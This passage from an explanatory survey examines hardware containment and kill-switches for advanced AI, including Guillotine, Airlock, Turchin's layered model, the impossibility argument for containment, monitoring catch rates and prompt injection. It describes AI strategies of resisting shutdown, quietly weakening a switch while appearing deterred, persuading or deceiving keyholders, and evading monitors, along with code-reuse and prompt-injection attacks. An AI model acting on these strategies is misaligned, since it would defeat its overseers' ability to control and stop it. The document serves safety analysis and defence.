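| Decapitation | The switches damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
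| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and their support systems | Impossible |

The milder levels matter because operators will be readier to act on a doubtful alarm if they can undo the response.

Seven administrators control the levels from a console with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. Five must agree to loosen the AI's restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. An AI that had won over four administrators could not get itself released, and the other three could still shut it down. The drawback is that any three administrators can also stop a useful service.

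Some failures trigger the fail-safes automatically, as with many emergency stops in industry. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular heartbeat signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. It also goes offline if the guard software detects an error in itself. The guard software can tighten the restrictions without the administrators but can never loosen them.

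The console also checks that the Guillotine hardware is genuine before it loads an AI. Inspectors would look for tampering and for extra equipment that the AI had persuaded a technician to install. Mickens and colleagues want laws that require dangerous AIs to run on such systems. They would also reduce the legal liability of companies that comply, because Guillotine would make an AI more expensive to operate.

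### What engineers have built

Guillotine is only a design. Mickens and colleagues report no prototype, no measurements of its speed and no attempts to break it.

Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, have built a related system called Airlock, which runs an AI agent's software in one virtual machine and a supervisor in another. A security feature of Arm processors isolates the two from each other and keeps both private from the rest of the computer. The agent can reach files and the network only through the supervisor, which checks each request against the user's rules and holds the passwords. These limits should hold even if the agent takes over its entire virtual machine. The supervisor can also send a record of each new web connection to an outside ledger before the connection opens, so an intruder who later took over the supervisor could not secretly rewrite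 the history. This comes close to the trustworthy logs that Babcock and colleagues asked for.

Abdollahi and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each six times with Airlock and six times without. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. Work on the local machine slowed by a third, but this added little to the total because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The delay from this kind of containment is evidently small enough to be practical for agents.

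These results are little evidence of how well Airlock would contain a determined AI. The language model ran on OpenAI's servers, so Airlock confined the agent's tools and files but not the model's weights. The two virtual machines also share a processor, which leaves open some of the side channels that Guillotine's separate cores would remove. Airlock relies on the processor's firmware and offers no protection against physical attacks. The tests used a development board in place of Arm chips that were not yet available.

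The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that protected areas on conventional processors were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the AI's weights, do all the computation internally and expose only a minimal interface. Like Guillotine, which is also only a proposal, the module would restrict the AI's own hardware.

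### Turchin's nuclear model

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) tries to design the strongest possible container for an AI by combining every idea he could find, more than 50 by his count. He organises them like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. A plant's designers try to prevent a runaway chain reaction rather than contain a nuclear explosion, and Turchin thinks that preventing unlimited self-improvement should play the same role for AI.

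| Level | In a nuclear plant | Around an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel too dilute to explode like a bomb | Goals and structure that make failures harmless |
| Detection and shutdown | Emergency rods that stop the reaction when neutrons increase | Limits on self-improvement, and tripwires that stop the AI |
| Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | No uncontrolled connection to the outside world |
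| Measures after an escape | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Remote attempts to find and stop the AI |

The second level is meant to catch what Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners. An AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision might be briefly visible. Turchin acknowledges that the decision is harder to detect in neural networks, because people can't easily read their internal workings.

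Turchin proposes hardware safeguards at several levels of containment. He would put critical code in ROM and fix a trained neural network so that nothing can modify it. He thinks a determined AI could get around a Harvard architecture, but only slowly and visibly. To turn the AI off, he suggests, among other methods, a separate circuit that monitors its behaviour and a power supply that stops unless people confirm every hour that it should continue.

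Turchin also suggests making the AI too large to smuggle out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly notes that files of a terabyte or more are harder to steal covertly. Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about three months at 1 megabit per second. A slow connection therefore protects the weights even if nobody detects the attack, although he points out that an AI might compress itself into a smaller program.

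For his estimate, Turchin counts about 30 measures that people could use together. He assumes that each would fail 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all 30 fail is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. The 90% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Against an AI that could defeat each measure 99% of the time, all 30 would fail with a probability of about 74%.

This helps to explain his conclusion that such a system might hold an AI of roughly human level but not a runaway superintelligence. Its main use would be to keep a human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence. He guesses that an AI as capable as about ten people working together could be useful and safe to contain, while one equal to more than a thousand people would break most of the defences. He also wants people to use a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of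 disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90% over a thousand uses but only 37% over ten thousand.

### When layers fail together

All these estimates multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand. If a single flaw causes every failure, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third layers add no protection.

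Most real systems probably lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the chance of a flaw that defeats all three layers at once, and *r* the chance that any one layer fails when no such flaw exists. The chance that all three fail is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*³.

Suppose *s* is 2%. If each layer still fails one time in ten overall, *r* must be about 8.2%. All three layers then fail together about 2.05% of the time, roughly 20 times as often as independent layers would. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding more layers with the same flaw could not reduce it below 2%.

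*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven ways of training or designing AIs to behave well, and finds that the cheapest ones share almost all their weaknesses. It therefore recommends favouring safeguards that fail in different circumstances, even if each is less reliable. The analysis is exploratory and leaves out containment, but its recommendation supports hardware layers, which can work even when training has gone wrong.

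Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities this way is harder to answer. As Turchin reports it, the stages are not independent, because a sufficiently powerful agent may get through all of them. Unlike a reactor, an AI might search its containment for weaknesses, and whatever skill got it past the first stage would help with the second. In the formula, *s* then includes the chance that the AI is capable enough to defeat every stage, which could be close to 1 for a superintelligence.

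### Which hardware layers are independent

Turchin calls layers independent if the failure of one does not make another less effective. The Fukushima plant lacked this independence because it kept pools of spent fuel inside the reactor building, where the meltdown affected them. At Chernobyl, the emergency rods briefly increased the reaction and contributed to the disaster.

By this standard, Guillotine has fewer layers than it seems to. The lock on executable memory, the network filter and the activity logs all depend on the guard. An AI that took over the guard could probably defeat all three, so they count as roughly one layer. The guard's separate cores protect it from flaws in the AI's own software, but if the same company designed both sets of cores, one design error could affect both.

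The cable-cutting switches work by different physical means, but something still has to trigger them. The misbehaviour detector is part of the guard software, so an AI that had quietly taken over the guard might suppress the alarm and keep the heartbeats going. The administrators could still act if they noticed. A detector that is itself an AI could also share blind spots with the AI it monitors. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes one practitioner's rule that the AI producing the work and the AI checking it should be developed and run separately.

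Simple physical limits depend least on other safeguards. A slow cable stays slow even if the AI controls the guard, and the AI can't use a radio transmitter that was never installed. These limits also restrict legitimate work, so an owner may be tempted to remove them.

Nearly every layer involves people, who write the guard's software, inspect the machines, replace the cables and vote at the console. If each of Guillotine's seven administrators independently had a one-in-ten chance of giving in to the AI, the chance of at least five giving in would be about 1 in 5,700. If the same argument or threat would work on all of them or none, that chance rises to one in ten. Administrators from different organisations who don't know one another and never talk to the AI would be closer to independent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than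 50 participants are working on a standard that covers insiders and suppliers as well as computers and buildings, though it focuses mainly on attacks by governments.

Commercial pressure could also defeat several layers at once, because a company racing its competitors may cut back on hardware, monitoring and testing. Even cheap containment is often missing. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on confining AI coding agents on Apple computers, reports anecdotal evidence that most users run such agents without any sandbox. Turchin expects a complete version of his system to cost billions of dollars, and warns that it might encourage its owners to try riskier experiments. The system would also slow careful projects, giving an advantage to those that skipped it.

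## The case that a superintelligence would get past hardware safeguards

Sceptics object to hardware safeguards for different reasons, and some disagree with each other. One of the sharpest critics of the worldwide kill-switch thinks a sealed container gives people a good chance, while others think computability theory rules out containment altogether. Sceptics also question how an AI would behave if it knew about the safeguards, and whether the people in charge of them could resist it.

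### Hunting an AI that has already spread

Donald Hobson, who studied mathematics at Cambridge, published an open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy in September 2024. He thinks a box (an isolated system that holds the AI) heavily favours the defender, because complexity helps the attacker and the world outside will always be more complicated than one carefully built box. In his view, a plan to destroy the AI after it has spread therefore gives up the defender's best position.

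Information is hard to destroy. A kill signal can't wipe a disconnected hard drive, because erasing a drive takes energy. Data can also survive on paper, on photographic film or in the fine structure of a 3D-printed object. Hobson imagines a solar-powered gadget that a farmer left in a field to count sheep. The farmer has since died, and nobody knows the gadget is there.

How much this matters depends on how much the AI has to store. The 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 would fill about 270 million printed pages, at 3,000 characters a page, and wouldn't fit on the sheep counter. An ordinary hard drive in a drawer could hold them. Hobson adds that the key ideas for building a similar AI might fit on a postcard. For a system like today's, though, anyone who followed those ideas would still need enormous computers to train the new AI.

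A copy of the AI on an unplugged disk does nothing until somebody loads it onto a machine. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want to stop the AI from returning to cleaned devices, so defenders would not need to find every copy if they guarded every machine capable of running one. This is a smaller job while only large data centres are powerful enough to run the AI, but the defenders would have to keep guarding machines indefinitely.

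Much of Hobson's case is political. He accepts that a "hypercompetent civilization" could coordinate to build the whole system, but argues that it wouldn't need to, because it would not have let an unsafe AI onto the internet. In a less competent one, the AI might convince 99.9% of people that superintelligence is impossible, and the remaining few would have to persuade everyone else to give up their hard drives.

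Wittkotter and Yampolskiy partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that a superintelligence in control of one country could threaten all the others, and ask what would happen if it compromised the government of China, Russia or the United States. They also argue that their safeguards would be worth the cost even if no superintelligence ever appeared, since they would improve ordinary cybersecurity. That gives companies a selfish reason to install guard devices without waiting for a treaty, but it gives governments much less reason to accept a kill-switch, because few would want a foreign authority to be able to reset their computers.

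Hobson's dilemma isn't conclusive, because an otherwise careful world could still need the worldwide switch if a single reckless developer released an AI. But the switch needs roughly as much international cooperation as a ban on building superintelligence, and it has to work against an opponent that is already active. His objections are much weaker against a container in a single data centre, which its owner can build without anyone else's agreement.

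### The theorem about harmful programs

The mathematical objection applies to the data centre too. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) defines containment exactly. The AI runs a program *R* on an input *D*, which could be as complex as the state of the world. It is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running *R* on *D* will harm people, *and allows it to act otherwise*.

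Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always gives the right answer. No such procedure exists, because it would solve the halting problem, the question of whether any given program ever finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues call the program in their proof HaltHarm. It runs any program *T* on an input *I* and then does something harmful, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

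For example, let *T* go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and mathematicians spent more than two and a half centuries trying to prove it. A perfect harm checker could settle the conjecture by reporting whether HaltHarm is dangerous. It could determine in the same way whether any other program *T* stops, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T*.

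His proof starts by assuming that some procedure can always tell whether a program halts. Somebody could then write a contrary program that reads another program's code and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when given its own code. If the answer is "halts", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it halts. When the contrary program is given its own code, either answer is wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

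Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

A control strategy that blocked every program would never let a harmful one through. It fails the definition only because the words "and allows it to act otherwise" require it to let harmless programs run. A less extreme strategy would run only the programs it could prove harmless within a fixed time. The theorem therefore rules out a strategy that sorts every program correctly, but not one that blocks some harmless programs to be sure of stopping the harmful ones.

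Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a cautious sorter would be of little use. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for restricted jobs such as train scheduling, but people would want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which need a general program with the whole world as its input. This is a good argument against proving the AI itself safe, but it doesn't apply to a guard device, whose short program engineers can verify.

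In another online discussion, Hobson points out that the halting problem is a worst-case result, and that most agents aren't as ambiguous as they could be. Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard prediction is with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best known one with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps, and at the time of their paper about 40 other five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none of them runs longer before stopping. This is an example of Hobson's point, because people settled this case with enough work even though no general method exists for machines of every size.

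However, a superintelligence might differ from most agents because it could deliberately make its plans hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, yet are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. They don't think it is obvious that people could have the same confidence about a superintelligence.

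In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts the theorem and adds limits from logic and ethics. One is that an AI can't consistently obey a command such as "Disobey this order". This shows that some commands are contradictory, but it has little bearing on a locked memory, which doesn't work by giving commands. Haider's definition of complete control is also demanding, since people must predict all of an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Haider rejects that goal and recommends imperfect containment with a small error rate, which is close to what supporters of layered hardware want.

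Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the kill-switch proposal with Wittkotter, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The proposal is consistent with this view because it aims for safety rather than full control. He and Wittkotter define safety as keeping harm below a threshold set by legislators or courts.

### Knowing when to use the switch

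Cutting an AI's power doesn't require solving the halting problem, and a timer could turn the AI off every evening without predicting anything. But a switch that people use only in an emergency requires somebody to recognise the emergency. The operator then has to judge whether the AI will cause harm, instead of anyone determining this from its code. Hobson objects that the kill-switch proposal doesn't explain how people would find out about the AI, which would act openly only once it thought that people knowing it existed posed little threat.

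Imperfect detection can still be useful. According to Axios's account of Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never.

The average catch rate was about half. If every attack had a 50% chance of being noticed on each trial, only about one in a thousand would escape all ten trials, and probably none of the 40 would. Half of them did, so whether an attack escaped depended mostly on the attack rather than on luck. An AI that found an attack the monitor misses could use it again and again, and repeated checks by the same monitor would help very little. The research organisation METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some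 of which Anthropic has fixed.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one action in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions there would be about 10,000 false alarms and one real attack. Operators can't destroy the hardware each time, which is why Guillotine's milder levels matter. A patient AI might cause false alarms until the operators stopped taking them seriously.

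There is no agreed standard for what counts as a real alarm either. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It also finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. Visible warning signs are mildly encouraging because they give people a chance to prepare, but a more capable AI might learn to hide them.

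### An AI that knows about the switch

An AI could resist being turned off even if it doesn't fear death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody turns it off first, so disabling the switch helps it achieve its objective. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal. Two obvious strategies for a capable AI are to disable the switch before anyone notices and to appear harmless so that nobody uses it.

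Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites experiments with game-playing agents trained to be curious. Dying only sent the agents back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar. They presumably had no idea what an off-switch was, so this is weak evidence about a superintelligence. It does show that an agent can learn to avoid an ending while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with survival.

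Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose using this motive to deter an AI from attacking, by threatening to destroy it if it does. But the AI's chance of being destroyed can change over time. In the earlier example, the AI gained 100 if its attack succeeded, lost 100 if it was destroyed, and gained 10 if it cooperated. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of being destroyed, attacking is worth 40 − 60 = −20, so it cooperates. If it could quietly weaken the switch until that chance fell to 20%, attacking would be worth 80 − 20 = 60. It would do best to cooperate now and attack later, and until it attacked, it would look just like an AI that had been permanently deterred.

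Random inspections would make this strategy riskier for the superintelligence, as would other AIs that reported what it was doing. These deterrents may be enough if weakening the switch requires many separate actions that people can observe, but they would only delay the AI if it needs just one hidden flaw.

Other researchers have tried to remove the AI's reason to resist. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes work by Google's DeepMind and Oxford University on a "red button" for learning agents. The researchers wanted agents not to learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

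A related idea, utility indifference, is to design the AI's goals so that it values shutting down and continuing equally. If finishing a task is worth 10 points, the AI also gets 10 points for being shut down. It then has no reason to fight the switch or to protect it. If the AI loses one point by maintaining the switch, it gets 9 points for doing so and 10 for letting the switch break. Haider reports that Soares and colleagues identified this weakness in 2015, and that the AI might also build helper programs that ignore the switch.

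Conitzer considers going further and making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would help people only as a second choice, because it couldn't turn itself off. He proposes two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple off button between them. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be weak on purpose, so that any AI with worrying abilities could escape and press the button.

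For example, the developers could set up a public website that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet, either directly or by persuading a person to help, would use that access to turn itself off. Solving puzzles about what other people are thinking could also trigger the shutdown, so that an AI capable of manipulation would turn itself off, provided the puzzles were easier than manipulating a real person. Unlike the AI that an ordinary tripwire has to catch, this one would look for the tripwire rather than try to avoid it.

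The obvious danger is that the AI might turn itself off in a terrible way. It might destroy the world to make sure that nobody restarted it, or first create other AIs to check that the shutdown had worked. Conitzer would therefore make speed and minimal side effects part of the goal, though he acknowledges that these are hard to specify. He also sets out the conditions under which the plan would provably prevent a dangerous AI. Suppose that abilities could be measured on one scale, that an AI becomes dangerous at 80, and that it can leave the inner sandbox at 60. The plan works if:

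- the developers have anticipated every dangerous ability and made sure that a weaker version of it opens the inner sandbox;
- they test an AI somewhere between 60 and 80 before they try anything stronger;
- that AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button;
- the developers then stop building stronger AIs.

A jump from 55 to 85 between one model and the next would break the second condition. The third assumes that training has given the AI exactly the intended goal. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that was earlier instructed to complete every objective, and so might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary objective. The fourth depends on developers' restraint, and he worries that they would restart the AI inside a stronger sandbox. If an AI took years to escape, people could also come to rely on it and then lose it suddenly.

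His proposal doesn't combine well with deterrence, because an AI that wants to be shut down would see destruction as a reward. If it values destruction at +100 instead of −100, an attack in the earlier example is worth 100 whether it succeeds or fails, so the threat has no effect. An AI that couldn't reach the button might misbehave so that people would turn it off. Designers would have to choose between the two approaches, and making an AI want to be shut down also depends on successful training, which hardware safeguards were supposed to make less necessary.

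### Persuading the people who hold the keys

A hardware lock is only as reliable as the people who can open it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on RAND's work, suggests that Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that containment would not work. They turned to alignment, the effort to give AIs goals that people want them to have.

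Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would bar a superintelligence from direct, unsupervised contact with people, especially political leaders, and make it communicate through simpler AI programs that people monitor. This could work in a sealed data centre. Hobson, who is considering an AI already on the internet, thinks any channel to the people in charge might be enough, even a stranger in the street with an unsecured phone.

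He also doubts that key safes would solve the problem. Encryption protects a message only between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it. A person still has to write the message and somebody has to read it, and an AI could deceive either of them. It might also get hold of a genuine device and use it without learning the key inside. Digital signatures would limit the damage, because a device that only checks signatures can't be used to forge a kill signal. The AI would then have to reach one of the few devices that send signals, which are easier to guard than billions of receivers.

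Vermeer and Heitzenrater think that a failed attempt at persuasion may expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an important action and dividing secrets between them. Suppose that the code for releasing an AI is 1001. Two keyholders get random pieces, 1010 and 1100, and a third gets 1111. To recover the code, they compare the three pieces digit by digit, writing 1 where there is an odd number of 1s and 0 elsewhere. As with the one-time pad, someone with only two pieces learns nothing about the code.

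The AI could still persuade all three keyholders. As with Guillotine's administrators, the protection depends on their independence. An AI with a 10% chance of persuading each keyholder has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three if they decide independently, but a 10% chance if they would all respond to its story the same way. A faked emergency might get the same response from all three, because they would see the same false evidence.

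Requiring all three keyholders to agree makes it harder for the AI to get released, because it has to win over every one of them, but it makes a kill-switch easier to block, because the AI has to win over only one of them to keep running.

| Chance of persuading each keyholder | All three, if independent | All three, if one story convinces everyone or no one | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
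| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 90% | 99.9% |

Requiring three keyholders to agree makes an unauthorised release very unlikely. If the same rule applies to shutdown, however, the AI needs to persuade only one of them to block it, and with a 10% chance of persuading each, it would succeed 27% of the time. Guillotine sensibly sets different voting thresholds for tightening and loosening restrictions. Letting any single keyholder stop the AI would make a shutdown even harder to block, but one mistaken or malicious person could then turn off a service that many others relied on.

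Nobody knows which row of the table would apply to a superintelligence. If it had a 90% chance of persuading each keyholder, even ten independent keyholders would all give in about 35% of the time. Against a less persuasive AI, having several keyholders would help a great deal, especially if they got their information from separate sources and each had to report any attempt to influence them. An AI that needed all three would then risk being exposed by the first one who refused.

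## Does separating instructions from data constrain a neural network?

An AI that couldn't persuade any keyholder might still attack the machine that confines it, for instance by sending data that the machine runs as a program. A Harvard architecture is a good defence against this, but it is much more useful for a guard device than for the AI's own hardware, because a neural network's behaviour comes almost entirely from data.

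### An attack that separation stops

Imagine a toy machine that takes two numbers from a visitor and then locks a door. Its instructions and data share one memory.

| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copy the visitor's numbers into memory, starting at cell 2 |
| 1 | Go to cell 4 |
| 2 | Space for the first number |
| 3 | Space for the second number |
| 4 | Lock the door |
| 5 | Stop |

The programmer forgot to check how many numbers the visitor enters. Suppose a visitor enters 7, 7 and 92, and 92 is the machine's code for "unlock the door". The instruction in cell 0 copies the first 7 into cell 2, the second 7 into cell 3 and the 92 into cell 4, overwriting the instruction "lock the door". The processor then moves on to cell 1, which sends it to cell 4, where it fetches the 92 and unlocks the door.

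On a Harvard machine, the three numbers go into the first three cells of the data memory, while "lock the door" stays in the instruction memory. The processor never fetches the 92 as an instruction, so it locks the door as usual.

The third number has still overwritten a data cell. If that cell held the number of the door to lock, the machine would now lock door 92 and leave the right one open. Separation stops the visitor from adding an instruction, but bad data can still change what the existing instructions do.

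Ordinary computers get much of this protection without separate memories, because their processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable and refuse to fetch instructions from it. Under the usual policy, a program can write to a region or run code from it, but not both. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, date hardware support for this to 2003, although researchers had known about the weakness since the 1970s. They count it as one of several defences that together took about three decades to bring the problem under control. Others include placing programs at random positions in memory, so that attackers don't know where anything is.

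According to *Eternal War in Memory* (2014), these defences made attacks much harder, but several kinds of attack, including code reuse, still worked against all the protections then in common use.

### Code reuse and the AVC Advantage

Code reuse means making a machine do something unintended by chaining instructions it already contains. Kayaalp, Ozsoy and colleagues explain in *Branch Regulation* that code reuse gets past measures that stop a processor from running code in data memory, because the attacker doesn't need to put any code there.

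That leaves open whether it would work on a machine with strict separation and very little code to reuse. Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues tested this on the Sequoia AVC Advantage, an electronic voting machine, in *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (2009). Its design dated from the early 1980s, and New Jersey and Louisiana were still using versions of the machine.

The AVC Advantage voting machine kept all its software in three ROM chips of 64 kilobytes each. If the processor tried to fetch an instruction from writable memory, a circuit interrupted it and the machine halted with an error message. Checkoway and colleagues call it "a true Harvard-architecture machine". They contrast it with desktop computers, where software can ask the operating system to change which regions of memory are executable, a setting the voting machine did not have.

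The researchers nevertheless made the voting machine do whatever they wanted, including altering the result of an election. They supplied only data, on a memory cartridge, and did not replace the processor or the ROM chips. A 16-kilobyte section of the existing software contained enough fragments to build any computation. The researchers had no source code or internal documents, and the work took them less than 16 person-months. They estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000. The machine came from a lot of five that a colleague had bought at a government auction for $82.

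The separation worked as its designers intended, since the processor never ran an instruction from writable memory. But the instructions in ROM were varied enough to be combined to do almost anything. An attacker who can choose the order in which a machine's instructions run can therefore change its behaviour without changing the instructions.

To take control of the order in which the machine ran its instructions, the attackers also needed an ordinary programming error, which they found in how it handled data from a cartridge. This is encouraging for guard devices, because their programs can be short, and short programs are less likely to contain such an error.

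Using the cartridge also required physical access to the machine, which Checkoway and colleagues considered realistic because officials often left voting machines unattended before elections. An AI would find it easier to begin an attack on a guard device on its data connection, because the guard is designed to receive the AI's data continuously.

The researchers relied on a form of code reuse first published in 2007, about two decades after the machine was designed. A superintelligence might invent comparably novel techniques much faster. The ROM's contents also stayed the same throughout the attack, so the hash check that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose for guard software would not have detected that the machine was stealing votes.

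Control-flow integrity, one defence against code reuse, checks that a program jumps only to places its programmer intended. This restricts the order in which instructions run as well as their content, so a Harvard guard device would benefit from it too.

### A fixed program that follows a table

Code-reuse attacks depend on an error, but an interpreter treats data as commands, so data can determine a machine's behaviour even when every instruction works as intended.

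Suppose a Harvard machine controls another door. Its program, in ROM, repeats three steps:

1. Read the next digit, which is 0 or 1.
2. Find the table entry for the machine's current state and that digit.
3. Open the door or keep it closed, as the entry specifies, and move to the state it names.

The table is in writable memory. The machine starts in state A.

| Current state | If the digit is 0 | If the digit is 1 |
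|---|---|---|
| A | Keep closed, stay in A | Keep closed, go to B |
| B | Keep closed, go to A | Open, go to A |

With this table, the door opens only after two 1s in a row. If someone enters 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine goes through states A, B, A and B, and opens the door on the fifth digit.

Changing the first entry to "open, stay in A" makes the door open as soon as anyone enters a 0. Whoever can write to the table therefore decides who gets in. The program in ROM has not changed and contains no error, so an inspector who examined only the instruction memory would find nothing wrong.

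This table can describe only simple behaviour, but the principle is very general. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one fixed machine can do the work of any other if it receives a description of that machine as data. Programmers sometimes create this ability by accident. Attackers, for example, have built a small virtual computer inside an image file, using the operations of an image-compression format as its parts.

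The table can't add actions to the two that the fixed program offers, "open" and "keep closed". If the machine had no motor to open the door, no table could make it do so. A fixed program with writable data is therefore much safer when its few possible actions are all harmless.

### Weights, context and notes

A neural network's inference program is like the three steps in ROM, and its weights are like the table. Suppose a tiny network decides whether to release a file. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 1 if a particular supervisor has approved the release and 0 otherwise. The fixed program calculates

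*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and releases the file if the result is greater than 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.6, one approval gives 0.6 and two give 1.2, so both supervisors have to agree. With weights of 1.2 and 0, the first supervisor can release the file alone, and the second no longer matters. The program multiplies, adds and compares in the same way in both cases.

Large networks have billions of weights in place of two, but the same point applies.

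Even if engineers write-protected the weights, the working context would still change what the system does. With the same weights, a model can translate a letter, criticise it or write a reply, depending on the text that comes before the letter. A long context can describe a procedure for the model to follow, with conditions and repeated steps, much as the table did for the door.

Many AI systems also have external memory, such as files or a database where the model can save notes and read them later. Suppose a model saves a note about a better way to do some task, and the system loads that note every morning. The system then behaves differently, even though its program and weights haven't changed. Clearing the context each night wouldn't undo the change, because the note is stored outside the context.

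Making the code read-only would not remove the worry in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* about an AI that modifies itself, because a neural network's behaviour can change while its code stays the same.

A Harvard architecture would still prevent an AI from installing a faster inference program, for instance, or running ordinary malicious software directly on its own processor. The AI might get around this by interpreting the forbidden program step by step, but an interpreted program usually runs many times slower. Turchin's judgement that a Harvard architecture would slow a determined AI down seems right for this kind of workaround, but it is wrong for anything the AI can do through its weights and context, because the fixed program processes those at full speed.

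The delay also disappears if the AI can use another computer. AI agents often have a tool that sends the code they write to an ordinary machine, which runs it, even though that code is only text on the AI's own processor. The designers would have to restrict every machine the AI can send programs to, or do without the tool.

### Can language models tell instructions from data?

Researchers use "instruction-data separation" for a second problem, concerning the text a language model reads. A model in an email program might receive the instruction "summarise my messages", followed by the messages. If one of them contains the sentence "send a reply to confirm", the model may send the reply. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection.

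In a language model, separating instructions from data concerns which sentences the model acts on, whereas a Harvard architecture determines which numbers a processor can run as machine instructions. A model running on a perfect Harvard machine could still act on a command hidden in an email, because the processor treats both the email and the owner's instructions as data.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models do this by putting a short, unrelated question into either the instructions or the data and looking for its answer in the output. In one example, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question instead of analysing it as part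 of the text.

Their dataset contains 9,160 such cases, and they calculate two scores. Utility is the share of questions the model answers when they are in the instructions. Separation is the share of those answered questions that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its utility is 80% and its separation is 20/80, or 25%.

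The nine models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures. Larger or newer models in the same family tended to do worse, possibly because they were better at carrying out two tasks at once. The researchers then tried three ways to improve the scores. These are the averages for the seven models whose weights were openly available:

| Method | Separation | Utility |
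|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompts that explain which part is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompts optimised by computer | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly solved the problem on this test, but the models became noticeably less useful. With a carefully worded prompt, GPT-4 did much better than the open models, and its score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% without losing utility. Zverev and colleagues warn that it may have had an unfair advantage, because they had used GPT-4 to help create the dataset. GPT-4 still answered hundreds of questions it should have treated as data.

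These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do. The more lasting finding is that none of the nine had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data, so they had to infer the difference from context.

### Marking the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built such a mechanism into the model in a follow-up study, *ASIDE*. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. ASIDE splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Every token then has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The surrounding software decides which to use, so the sender of an email can't remove the marking through the email's wording.

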